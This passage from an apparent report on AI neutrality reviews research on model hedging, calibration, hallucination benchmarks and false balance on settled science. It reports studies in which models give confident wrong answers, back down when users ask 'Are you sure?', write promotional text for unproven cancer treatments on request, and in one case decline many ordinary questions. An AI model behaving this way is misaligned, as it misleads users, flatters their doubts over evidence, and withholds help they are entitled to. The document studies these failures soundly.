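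A perfect score doesn't make the hedges useful, though. A model that is right 56 per cent of the time could add "I'm 56 per cent sure" to everything and score 0, yet the reader would have no idea which answers to trust. To help with that, a model has to hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule shows how much a hedge should change the reader's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}$$

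If the model hedges every answer, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, so the odds don't change. The same is true of a permanent notice that the model can make mistakes. The notice might correct someone who thought the model was never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Measuring calibration also requires a right answer to compare with. Value questions don't have one, so nobody can measure whether a model's caution about them is well calibrated. The tests described below therefore use factual questions with known answers and are not designed around political disputes.

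### How much the hedges were worth in one test

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The 142 factual questions came from existing tests of trivia, geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions. Each model got every question twice, once in full and once with the subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the shortened question is to ask which chief.

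Two raters coded the hedges that the models produced without being asked how confident they were, since those are what an ordinary user sees. The raters counted phrases like "I think" and "might" as hedges, and put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements.

The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so a hedge was 2.2 times as common on a wrong answer. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. However, three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

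These figures are enough to work out how often the models were wrong overall. If $e$ is the overall error rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.640}{0.360} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{0.247}{0.111}$$

The left side is 1.78 and the last fraction is 2.23, so $e/(1-e)$ is about 0.80 and $e$ is about 44 per cent. The error rates that Sadi and colleagues report separately, 39.1 per cent on full questions and 52.0 per cent on incomplete ones, combine to the same figure. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would look roughly like this:

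| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 64% |
| Unhedged | 334 | 495 | 40% |
| All answers | 443 | 557 | 44% |

Overall, 44 per cent of the answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64 per cent, so a hedge is a modest warning of error. The other 83 per cent of answers had no hedge, and 40 per cent of those were still wrong. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would lose 62 right ones and still have 334 wrong ones.

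Sadi and colleagues summarise this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more cautiously than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If answers are sorted only as hedged or unhedged, the wrong answer is more cautious in about 22 per cent of pairs, the right answer is in 8 per cent, and the remaining 70 per cent are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. The paper's own figure, which also separates plain statements from emphatic ones, is 0.56.

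In the same data, nearly all the miscalibration comes from the unhedged answers, if readers take a hedge to mean "50 per cent sure" and anything else to mean "90 per cent sure". The 17 per cent of answers that were hedged were right 36 per cent of the time, and the other 83 per cent were right 60 per cent of the time. The ECE is therefore about 0.17 × 0.14 + 0.83 × 0.30, or 0.27. The models hedged too little on these questions, although critics of neutrality usually complain of too many hedges.

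When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong guesses, against 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models said what they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. If a model had replied "Assuming you mean Geronimo" instead of "I think", the user would have known what to check.

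The models did seem to recognise matters of opinion. Sadi and colleagues also asked 100 opinion questions, and raters judged 67.8 per cent of the answers to the clearly worded ones to be balanced. Balance is appropriate for such questions, but the result suggests that the models were better at recognising contested topics than gaps in their own knowledge.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the raters at first agreed poorly about what counted as a hedge, and reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring again. They also missed some real hedges because "likely" didn't count as one. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats, and the test included no commercial models such as Claude or ChatGPT. Hedging also varied a lot between models. Gemma 4 hedged 39 per cent of its wrong answers and Nemotron only 17.5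 per cent, so hedging probably doesn't have to be a weak signal of accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

Part of the explanation is that tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers train language models would produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, even if the training text contained no errors. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

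A model could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know", but most scoring doesn't reward that answer. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance is better than "I don't know". Sadi and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai's group, which argues that accuracy-only tests encourage hallucination for this reason.

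The obvious remedy is to penalise errors. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, an answer earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent confident. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90 per cent. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) prove the 1-point case and trace the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. To set a threshold of $t$, a tester can make the penalty $t/(1-t)$ points.

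Penalties of this kind affect whether a model answers, but not how it words the answer. If "Paris" and "I think it's Paris" earn the same mark, the test does not reward the model for saving "I think" for doubtful cases. Other parts of training then determine the wording, including rankings that favour answers nobody will find partisan. This may be why a model hedges by topic rather than by likelihood of error, although Sadi and colleagues tested only behaviour, not its causes.

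### How often the newest models guess

When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test called AA-Omniscience, it also wrote that a test with no penalty for errors gives models, and the companies training them, an incentive to attempt every question. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including business, health, law and software, and models have to answer without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as "the proportion of incorrect answers out of all non-correct responses":

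$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that the rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. It reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Claude and GPT figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.

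GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Its rate of 11 per cent applies to the other 42 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to about 5 per cent of all the questions.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions.

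| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Opus 5.5 answered seven more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon did, but a definite answer from Carbon was more likely to be right. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can check them easily might prefer Opus. By declining to answer when it lacks the answer, Carbon gives the reader much better information than the hedges in Sadi and colleagues' test did.

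A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. Those figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate somewhat above half. The net score subtracts only one point for each wrong answer, so a guess with a better than even chance of being right raises the score on average.

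Newer models do not always guess less, either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92 to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test. On the current version, the rate was 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and then rose to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Effort seems to matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort. Changes this large suggest that the rate depends heavily on how developers train and configure a model, not just on how much factual knowledge it contains.

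The test records whether an answer was correct, incorrect, partial or missing, but has no category for a wrong answer with a suitable hedge. A model could therefore lower its rate without getting better at hedging appropriately.

### Training models to state their confidence

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't work very well. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, cites earlier research in which models' self-reported confidence was far too high. Asking the same question many times and counting how often the model repeats its answer takes more computation and has the same problem.

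Pham and Tran instead train a separate component to estimate confidence when a model's own knowledge conflicts with a document it has retrieved. Their example is from May 2024, when a search engine repeated a forum joke about putting glue in pizza sauce as advice, with no warning in the wording. In their system, a model first writes out its knowledge about the question six times. Facts it has learned tend to appear every time, while guesses appear only sometimes. A small network uses this consistency and other signals to estimate the probability that each statement is true.

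The system then chooses how confidently to state the fact, using a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. In the simplest version, stating a fact with confidence $c$ earns $1-(1-c)^2$ if it is true and costs $c^2$ if it is false. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The average score is highest when the system's stated confidence, $c$, equals the probability that the fact is true, $p$. If that probability is 70 per cent, stating 70 per cent confidence scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.45 for stating 50 per cent. Overstating and understating confidence both lose points, so the system does best by reporting its actual confidence.

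That result depends on weighting truth and falsehood equally. If a true statement earns $U$ times as much and a false one costs $\lambda$ times as much, the best stated confidence satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{U}{\lambda} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Pham and Tran deliberately use unequal weights, so when two facts each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, their system states a useful one at 67 per cent confidence and a peripheral one at 20 per cent. The same formula shows how a developer could produce hedges that avoid offence. If training penalised errors on political topics four times as heavily as it rewarded true statements, a model that assigned a political claim 90 per cent confidence would score best by expressing 69 per cent. It would be more cautious about politics than about chemistry on equally good evidence, and the reader could not tell why.

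The method improved answers. Pham and Tran score a system by the percentage of answers it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Their method scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with a Llama model, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. As they had predicted, the gains disappeared where the underlying model lacked the information to answer. The method also passed the hedges to another language model, which wrote the final answer, so the study doesn't show how people would interpret them.

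### Hedges under pressure, and how people read them

A model may also become less certain because the user objects. *Jagged Judges* cites an earlier experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" a single time lowered models' accuracy by 5 to 25 per cent. A user who sees a model back down might reasonably conclude that the evidence was weak, even though only the user's tone had changed.

This instability also affects attempts to measure hedging. The Meta researchers had nine models grade how much the answers in Anthropic's Paired Prompts test hedged, then challenged the grades. On a yes-or-no scale, expressing mild doubt reversed 11.9 per cent of the verdicts, and falsely claiming that other reviewers disagreed reversed 54.0 per cent. The researchers had picked cases where the graders were likely to be uncertain, so these figures overstate how often verdicts on typical answers would be reversed.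 Across all the grading tasks, repeating a request or making trivial changes to it altered only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts. Automated grades of hedging are therefore fairly repeatable, though not necessarily correct, when nobody challenges the grader.

Sadi and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which users relied on whatever confidence the model expressed. They also cite findings that models' wording matches their internal uncertainty only moderately. If both findings are right, a confident error is more harmful than a hedged one, and a hedge on a settled fact can make people doubt something true. Giving the reason for a hedge offers the reader some protection, because a reader can check whether "estimates vary on how fast drivers would switch" but learns little from "views differ", which is true of almost everything.

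## Balance on questions the evidence has settled

When the evidence has settled a question, saying that "views differ" is misleading. A longer, balanced answer can also mislead, because it gives the rejected view its own paragraph and arguments. Research on newspapers helps explain how careful, impartial writers produce this false balance.

### How newspapers came to balance a settled question

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news articles and sampled about every sixth one, for a total of 636. Their standard for what scientists agreed on came mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

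In the sample, 340 articles dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of these, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. Only 6 per cent emphasised doubt, and another 6 per cent presented the human contribution alone. Most of the distortion therefore came from articles that gave the two views roughly equal attention.

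The Boykoffs cite an earlier argument that balance is a substitute for checking, since most journalists have neither the time nor the expertise to test a scientific claim but can always quote somebody from each side. They don't blame the reporters' politics. A chat model that can't test a claim could likewise present both sides instead.

The habit is also easy to exploit. In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balance became typical in 1990, after a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news and politicians overtook scientists as the most cited sources. In 1998 somebody leaked an industry plan to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If a rule gives half the space to any visible opponent, interested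 groups have a reason to create one. A model that treats online disagreement as a sign that a question is open has the same weakness.

It is less clear that this coverage misled the public, because the Boykoffs studied articles, not readers. The blog Inkstain, in *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), objected that surveys had repeatedly shown Americans accepting that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. However, the *Consensus Handbook* (2024) reports that people on average think 67 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the real figure is 97 per cent. Both can be true, since someone can accept a finding without knowing how many scientists accept it. Neither survey result shows what the newspapers contributed, which would take an experiment to establish.

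### What two opposing experts do to a reader

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports experiments in which readers saw exact figures for expert opinion. In the first set, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. Some also saw one excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

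In all three versions of the experiment, people who saw the excerpts distinguished less clearly between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The excerpts should have made no difference, because the counts already covered all the critics. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. In that version, people who saw the opposing excerpts gave the good films an average estimate of 84, compared with 89 from people who saw only the counts. The estimates for mediocre films hardly differed.

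The second experiment used statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. One was that a carbon tax would be a less expensive way to reduce emissions than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. Ninety-three per cent of the economists agreed, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. Another statement, that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, split the panel 38 to 36 per cent, with the rest uncertain. Each of the 402 participants saw one of four statements with the panel's percentages, and some also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

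The paired comments considerably reduced the agreement people perceived on the high-consensus statements but made little difference on the divided ones. They also made people less likely to think economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments did not affect how much agreement people perceived.

Koehler suggests several explanations but did not test them against each other. One is that people are bad at allowing for how the opinions they read were selected. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew that this one was unusual. Two opposing comments may also lead readers to picture two equal camps, or the conflict itself may make everything seem less certain.

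The usual remedy is to report the weight of evidence. The media researcher Sharon Dunwoody proposed that journalists keep both views but tell the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and the BBC's governing body and the US broadcaster NPR adopted similar guidance. The remedy does help. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which a statement about the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. But Koehler's participants had better information about the weight of evidence than any newspaper prints, and two short quotations still distorted their impressions.

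This suggests that a chat model only partly fixes a two-sided answer by adding "97 per cent of climate scientists agree". It is probably better to state the consensus and mention the dissent in a clause, without giving each side a spokesman. The evidence is indirect, since the participants weren't reading chat answers. Koehler also avoided subjects on which people already had strong opinions, and mainly measured what participants thought the experts believed rather than their own views.

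### Whether models retreat when the user has doubts

Some developers treat false balance as a failure. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, warns against suggesting "mixed opinions" about a dubious cancer remedy and against letting a user believe that the scientific consensus on climate change is in dispute. The worry is that a model can state the consensus but will hedge when the user seems doubtful.

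Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, collecting 135,000 responses. Some prompts concerned an established fact, such as that human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the question the same but varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

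An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus. False balance scores stayed near 0 and faithfulness scores near 3, however sceptical the user was. To detect smaller changes, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that present two sides. On climate change, none of the models resorted to false balance, but they reacted in three different ways.

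| Model | Change in assertive wording with a strongly sceptical user | Cheon's label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.119, from 0.066 to 0.185 | Reactive assertion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.054 | Surface hedging |
| Mistral 7B | +0.002 | Non-response |

With a sceptical user, Llama became almost three times as assertive, while its hedging and two-sided phrases stayed about the same. A second judge compared Llama's answers in pairs and rated the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral hardly changed. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of the models, so the changes were a response to scepticism and not just to emotion.

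Cheon then used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or sceptical. The probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72 per cent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady only because it largely failed to register the scepticism. A test of answers alone would pass both Mistral and Qwen, even though Qwen registered the scepticism and its answers still held steady. Cheon expects Mistral's kind of steadiness to fail when the topic changes or the conversation continues.

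Some of the results support that concern. With a sceptical user, Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly (+0.133) but vaccine myths slightly less strongly (−0.050), so a good result on one topic didn't carry over to another. Over five turns of growing pressure that ended in talk of conspiracy, Llama stated facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, its average score would have hidden the problem.

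The explanation is less convincing than the basic finding. Cheon presents Qwen as an example of robustness that should last, but it lost the most ground over the five turns. Mistral, whose robustness was supposed to be accidental, became more assertive. Cheon also copied activity from a neutral conversation into a sceptical one to show that the internal signal causes the behaviour, but the result was inconclusive. The paper reports 135,000 responses, but its breakdown gives 202,500. Cheon acknowledges that the models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial products.

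### Tests that do find trouble

Larger models also seem to answer ordinary questions on settled science fairly well. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, put physics questions to ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and had two experts mark the answers. ChatGPT said that gravitational waves exist, and the experts gave that answer 7 and 9 out of 10. On the open question of whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but not yet derive, it said that nobody has explained it yet. Collins and colleagues think that models mostly reproduce mainstream science because mainstream writing dominates the internet on technical subjects. If so, models would be less reliable on subjects where much of the writing online disputes the mainstream view.

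In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chat systems about nine conspiracy theories, posing as someone casually curious, for *Just Asking Questions* (2025). They recorded "bothsidesing" whenever an answer gave conspiracy claims equal standing with verified information.

The systems mostly debunked the theories about the 9/11 attacks, Barack Obama's birth certificate and chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails contain harmful substances). But on the assassination of President Kennedy, they all tended to offer several possibilities without committing to one. One ChatGPT answer mentioned the CIA before naming Lee Harvey Oswald. Grok-2 Mini performed worst overall, especially in its "Fun Mode". It claimed to have debunked the idea that 9/11 was an inside job, then listed websites that promote it. Gemini 1.5 Flash erred in the other direction by declining to answer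 36 of the questions.

Leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", didn't make the answers worse. The systems countered the theory with facts in 78 per cent of replies to leading questions and 73 per cent of replies to neutral ones. This fits Cheon's finding that scepticism can make a model firmer. All seven systems are now long out of date, so the study shows that false balance can happen and where to look for it, but not how common it is today.

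The Kennedy result also depends on whether one treats the question as settled. FitzGerald and colleagues include the Kennedy theory among those that investigators have comprehensively debunked, but they also attribute the unusual answers to the many open questions about the assassination. If some of those questions really are open, some of the balance was appropriate.

A different failure occurs in medicine. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, gave 14 models a series of five prompts about each of 30 cancer treatments, half established and half alternative. When the user's framing agreed with the evidence, 5.1 per cent of the conversations were unsafe, compared with 14.4 per cent when the user promoted an alternative treatment or doubted an established one. The rate ranged from under 1 per cent for Claude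 3.7 Sonnet to 37 per cent for a small DeepSeek model.

In 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, the model failed by writing the promotional text that the last prompt requested. Most of the failures were therefore not false balance, because the models wrote the user's side on request instead of presenting two sides. If a model counts as neutral when it argues a requested position, an advertisement for a useless cancer treatment could count as neutral, so that rule can't replace a separate requirement of accuracy.

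Kouzy and colleagues also found fewer unsafe answers when the five prompts formed one conversation than when the models saw each prompt separately (5.2 against 14.7 per cent). Cheon's models, by contrast, often did worse in longer conversations. The results probably differ because Cheon's user kept increasing the pressure, while the models in Kouzy's cancer study could refer back to their earlier corrections.

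These tests give little support to the claim that models routinely present settled science as a debate, but they do support a narrower concern about old conspiracy theories, badly configured products and users who ask for help with a false claim.

### When political parties dispute the facts

Neutrality and accuracy conflict most when a disputed fact is part of one party's platform. The US executive order on AI requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If neutrality means agreeing with each side equally often, a model can't do both when one side is right more often than the other.

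Suppose that testers take the same number of factual claims from each of two parties, and that a share $a$ of the first party's claims and a share $b$ of the second's are true. A perfectly accurate model agrees with each party exactly as often as that party is right. To agree with both equally often, it has to reject some true claims from one side or accept some false ones from the other. Its error rate across all the claims is then at least

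$$\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

If 14 of one party's 20 claims are true and 10 of the other's 20 are, a model that agrees with both parties equally often must make at least 4 mistakes in 40, or 10 per cent. Equal agreement is therefore a bad measure of neutrality for factual claims. The gap between the parties doesn't mean that either is generally more truthful, since it depends on which claims the testers choose.

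Rozado and Tetlock (2025), in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, therefore propose to measure a model's preference for one side's viewpoints (VP) separately from its epistemic integrity (EI), which covers things like recalling facts and testing claims fairly. They define ideological bias as

$$IB = VP \times (1 - EI)$$

A model with a preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of only 0.06, while the same preference with an integrity of 0.2 gives 0.48. The idea is that a preference doesn't count as bias if it comes from following the evidence. However, a single integrity score could hide bias, because a model that reasoned well about everything except one party's claims would have a high average and so a low bias score.

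### Why training on facts produced a political lean

One experiment may have made this conflict look worse than it is. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which give text a numerical score, to score true statements above false ones. They paired each of four collections of facts with each of three sizes of the base model Pythia, for 12 combinations. MIT News, in *Study*, quotes typical examples, such as that the British Museum is in London (true) and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false).

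The researchers then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair on one topic. For example, one pair included the left-leaning statement "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and a counterpart saying that paid leave should be voluntary and up to employers. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

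The idea that the facts favour the left doesn't explain the pattern across topics well. One party's claims do fit the evidence better on some topics, most obviously climate change. But among the models trained on facts, the left-leaning advantage was greatest for labour unions, while climate change showed no statistically detectable increase in left lean over the baseline. On the death penalty and taxation, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Many of the statements are also about what governments should do, so a model that has learned only to recognise truth has no correct score to give them.

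Slanted data is a more plausible explanation for the lean. Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in their collections of facts, about 2 per cent of one and less than 1 per cent of the others, but the lean remained. However, Pythia had already learned from The Pile, a huge collection of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, later estimated that 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile lean left and 1.8 per cent lean right. In the six training collections they studied, left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The political positions in the data also correlated strongly with those of the models ($r = 0.88$), though across only eight policy issues.

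Training on facts about rivers and museums may bring out a political lean because the models have learned an association. If factual, scientific writing and left-leaning opinions often appear together in the original training text, rewarding one could raise the score of the other. Fulay and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea with a model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for one of the four collections but not clearly for the rest, so simple wording patterns don't explain most of the lean. A subtler association could explain it, and larger models would be better at learning one.

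More recent experiments by Rozado and Tetlock help distinguish a political lean from judgments based on evidence. According to Rozado's 2026 update, thirty models judged matched material in which only the political cues changed, so a model following the evidence would have judged each version the same. When the models judged something like a mathematical proof or a CV from a left-wing or right-wing person, they favoured the left only modestly, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence itself had a political framing, such as a study of a policy's effects, the lean was larger and did not shrink in more capable models. Instructions to ignore politics reduced it only partly.

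Some of that remaining difference could be reasonable, because a finding that contradicts strong earlier evidence deserves more scrutiny than one that confirms it. But these results make it hard to defend every political lean as a by-product of accuracy. They don't justify removing every lean either, since the accurate answer to a question like what causes global warming will be closer to one side's view.

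### Sorting the question before answering it

Whether balance helps or harms accuracy therefore depends largely on how the model first classifies the question. The automated judge that Goldfarb and colleagues built also starts by classifying the question, using a flowchart, and then applies the standards below. The examples are invented.

| Type of prompt | Example | Standard for a neutral answer |
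|---|---|---|
| Purely factual | "Are humans causing global warming?" | Does not equate strongly and weakly supported claims |
| Directed | "Write a speech for a carbon tax." | Argues the requested position |
| Loaded | "Why do scientists fake temperature records?" | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should there be a carbon tax?" | Presents the views evenly and does not steer |
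| Open-ended | "What should I make of carbon taxes?" | Calls the matter nuanced only if it then explains real complexity |

The rule about nuance targets answers that call a subject complex and then argue for one side. The judge also checks for uneven attribution, such as stating one side's claims as facts but introducing the other side's with "critics allege".

Experts can apply these rules fairly consistently. Two experts independently labelled about 160 pairs of prompts and answers as neutral or not, with an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That score doesn't measure how often they agreed on the type of question. Goldfarb and colleagues had also not finished validating a separate judge of factual accuracy. The rule against false equivalence only works if the judge can already identify which claim has the stronger evidence.

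Models seem to balance their answers to some questions and not others, perhaps depending on the topic. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) instructed models to answer yes or no and found that they almost always complied. The exceptions clustered on LGBT rights and abortion, where models tended to give a balanced answer instead. Balance suits the moral questions on those topics, but a model that had learned to balance every question about abortion would also balance a medical question that has a known answer.

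To show the effect of sorting, each of the three climate questions here has two invented answers, one that applies balance uniformly and one that follows the weight of evidence.

| Question | Uniform balance | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are humans causing global warming? | "Many scientists attribute the warming to human activity, while others point to natural cycles. The debate continues." | "Yes. About 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that they are. Natural cycles do not explain the warming." |
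| How far would a given carbon price cut emissions? | "Supporters say it would cut them sharply. Critics say it would make almost no difference." | "It would probably cut them, but estimates vary, mainly because it is hard to predict how quickly drivers and power companies would switch." |
| Should there be a carbon tax? | "Supporters say it makes polluters pay. Opponents say it raises household bills and that humans aren't causing the warming anyway." | "That depends partly on how much cost you would accept now for the sake of people later. Supporters say it makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. Opponents say it raises household bills and gives the state too much say in what people buy." |

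On the first question, uniform balance produces an error. On the second, it replaces a range of estimates with two extremes and attributes them to political camps, so the reader learns who disagrees but not why. On the third, both answers are balanced, and the only important difference is that uniform balance repeats a false claim because some opponents of the tax make it. The better answer can leave that claim out without favouring the tax. If a user raised the claim, the model could correct it and still present the other objections at full strength.

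A model can also make the opposite mistake, as critics of false balance sometimes do, and treat a contested question as settled. If it treated the case for a carbon tax as settled because climate scientists agree about warming, it would present a political preference as a finding.

### Who decides, and for how long

Someone has to decide whether a question is settled, and every available authority has weaknesses. The Boykoffs relied on the IPCC. Goldfarb and colleagues relied on a panel of experts, and they concede that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set a different standard. They also gave each answer a single label, even where the experts disagreed.

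Official sources can contradict the evidence. In September 2025 the US President warned pregnant women against taking paracetamol, linking it to autism. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news coverage that presented the warning and the scientists' rebuttals as two equal sides. A model that gives weight to a claim because a government makes it, or because it is widely reported, would repeat that mistake. A model would also be wrong to treat the whole subject as settled. Scientists could firmly say that nobody had shown that paracetamol causes autism, but saying that it carries no risk at all would have been a stronger claim that needed its own evidence.

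A consensus can also change or take time to form. The IPCC became more confident about the human contribution over the years the Boykoffs studied, so a balanced article from 1990 is easier to excuse than one from 2002. Chat models have an additional problem because their training text stops at a certain date. FitzGerald and colleagues found that factual rebuttals were less consistent for recent claims, such as the claim that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life, than for older claims about 9/11.

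The chance that a settled finding is wrong is not a good reason to hedge everything. If 2 in every 100 settled findings eventually turned out to be wrong, a model that described all 100 as disputed would mislead readers about the other 98. It is more accurate to state the finding plainly, give the evidence for it, and look for newer evidence when the subject is changing quickly. Readers can then tell what would change the answer.

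Questions that mix fact and value are the hardest to sort, as the Boykoffs' own study shows. They also examined 367 articles on what to do about global warming, and 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. The Boykoffs counted this as a failure too, because they thought scientists had agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary.

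*Boykoff Revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) argued that this confused what science had found with what people should do about it, and that Maxwell Boykoff had quietly corrected the mistake in a later article. That article discusses a December 2007 debate in which a moderator asked the Republican presidential candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff pointed out that these are two questions. Scientists had a clear consensus about the cause, but the seriousness of the threat is a judgement that people can legitimately debate.

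The objection is largely right, and it means that balance was probably appropriate in many of the articles in that 78 per cent. But debates about action also contain factual questions. The economists in Koehler's experiment overwhelmingly agreed that a carbon tax would cost less than fuel-economy rules, and an article that presented them as evenly divided would have been wrong, even though their agreement doesn't settle whether there should be a tax. A model that gets the moderator's question should therefore answer yes to the part about human activity. It can then report the damage that scientists project and how certain they are, and leave the user to judge how serious the threat is.

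## Which viewpoints neutral answers leave out

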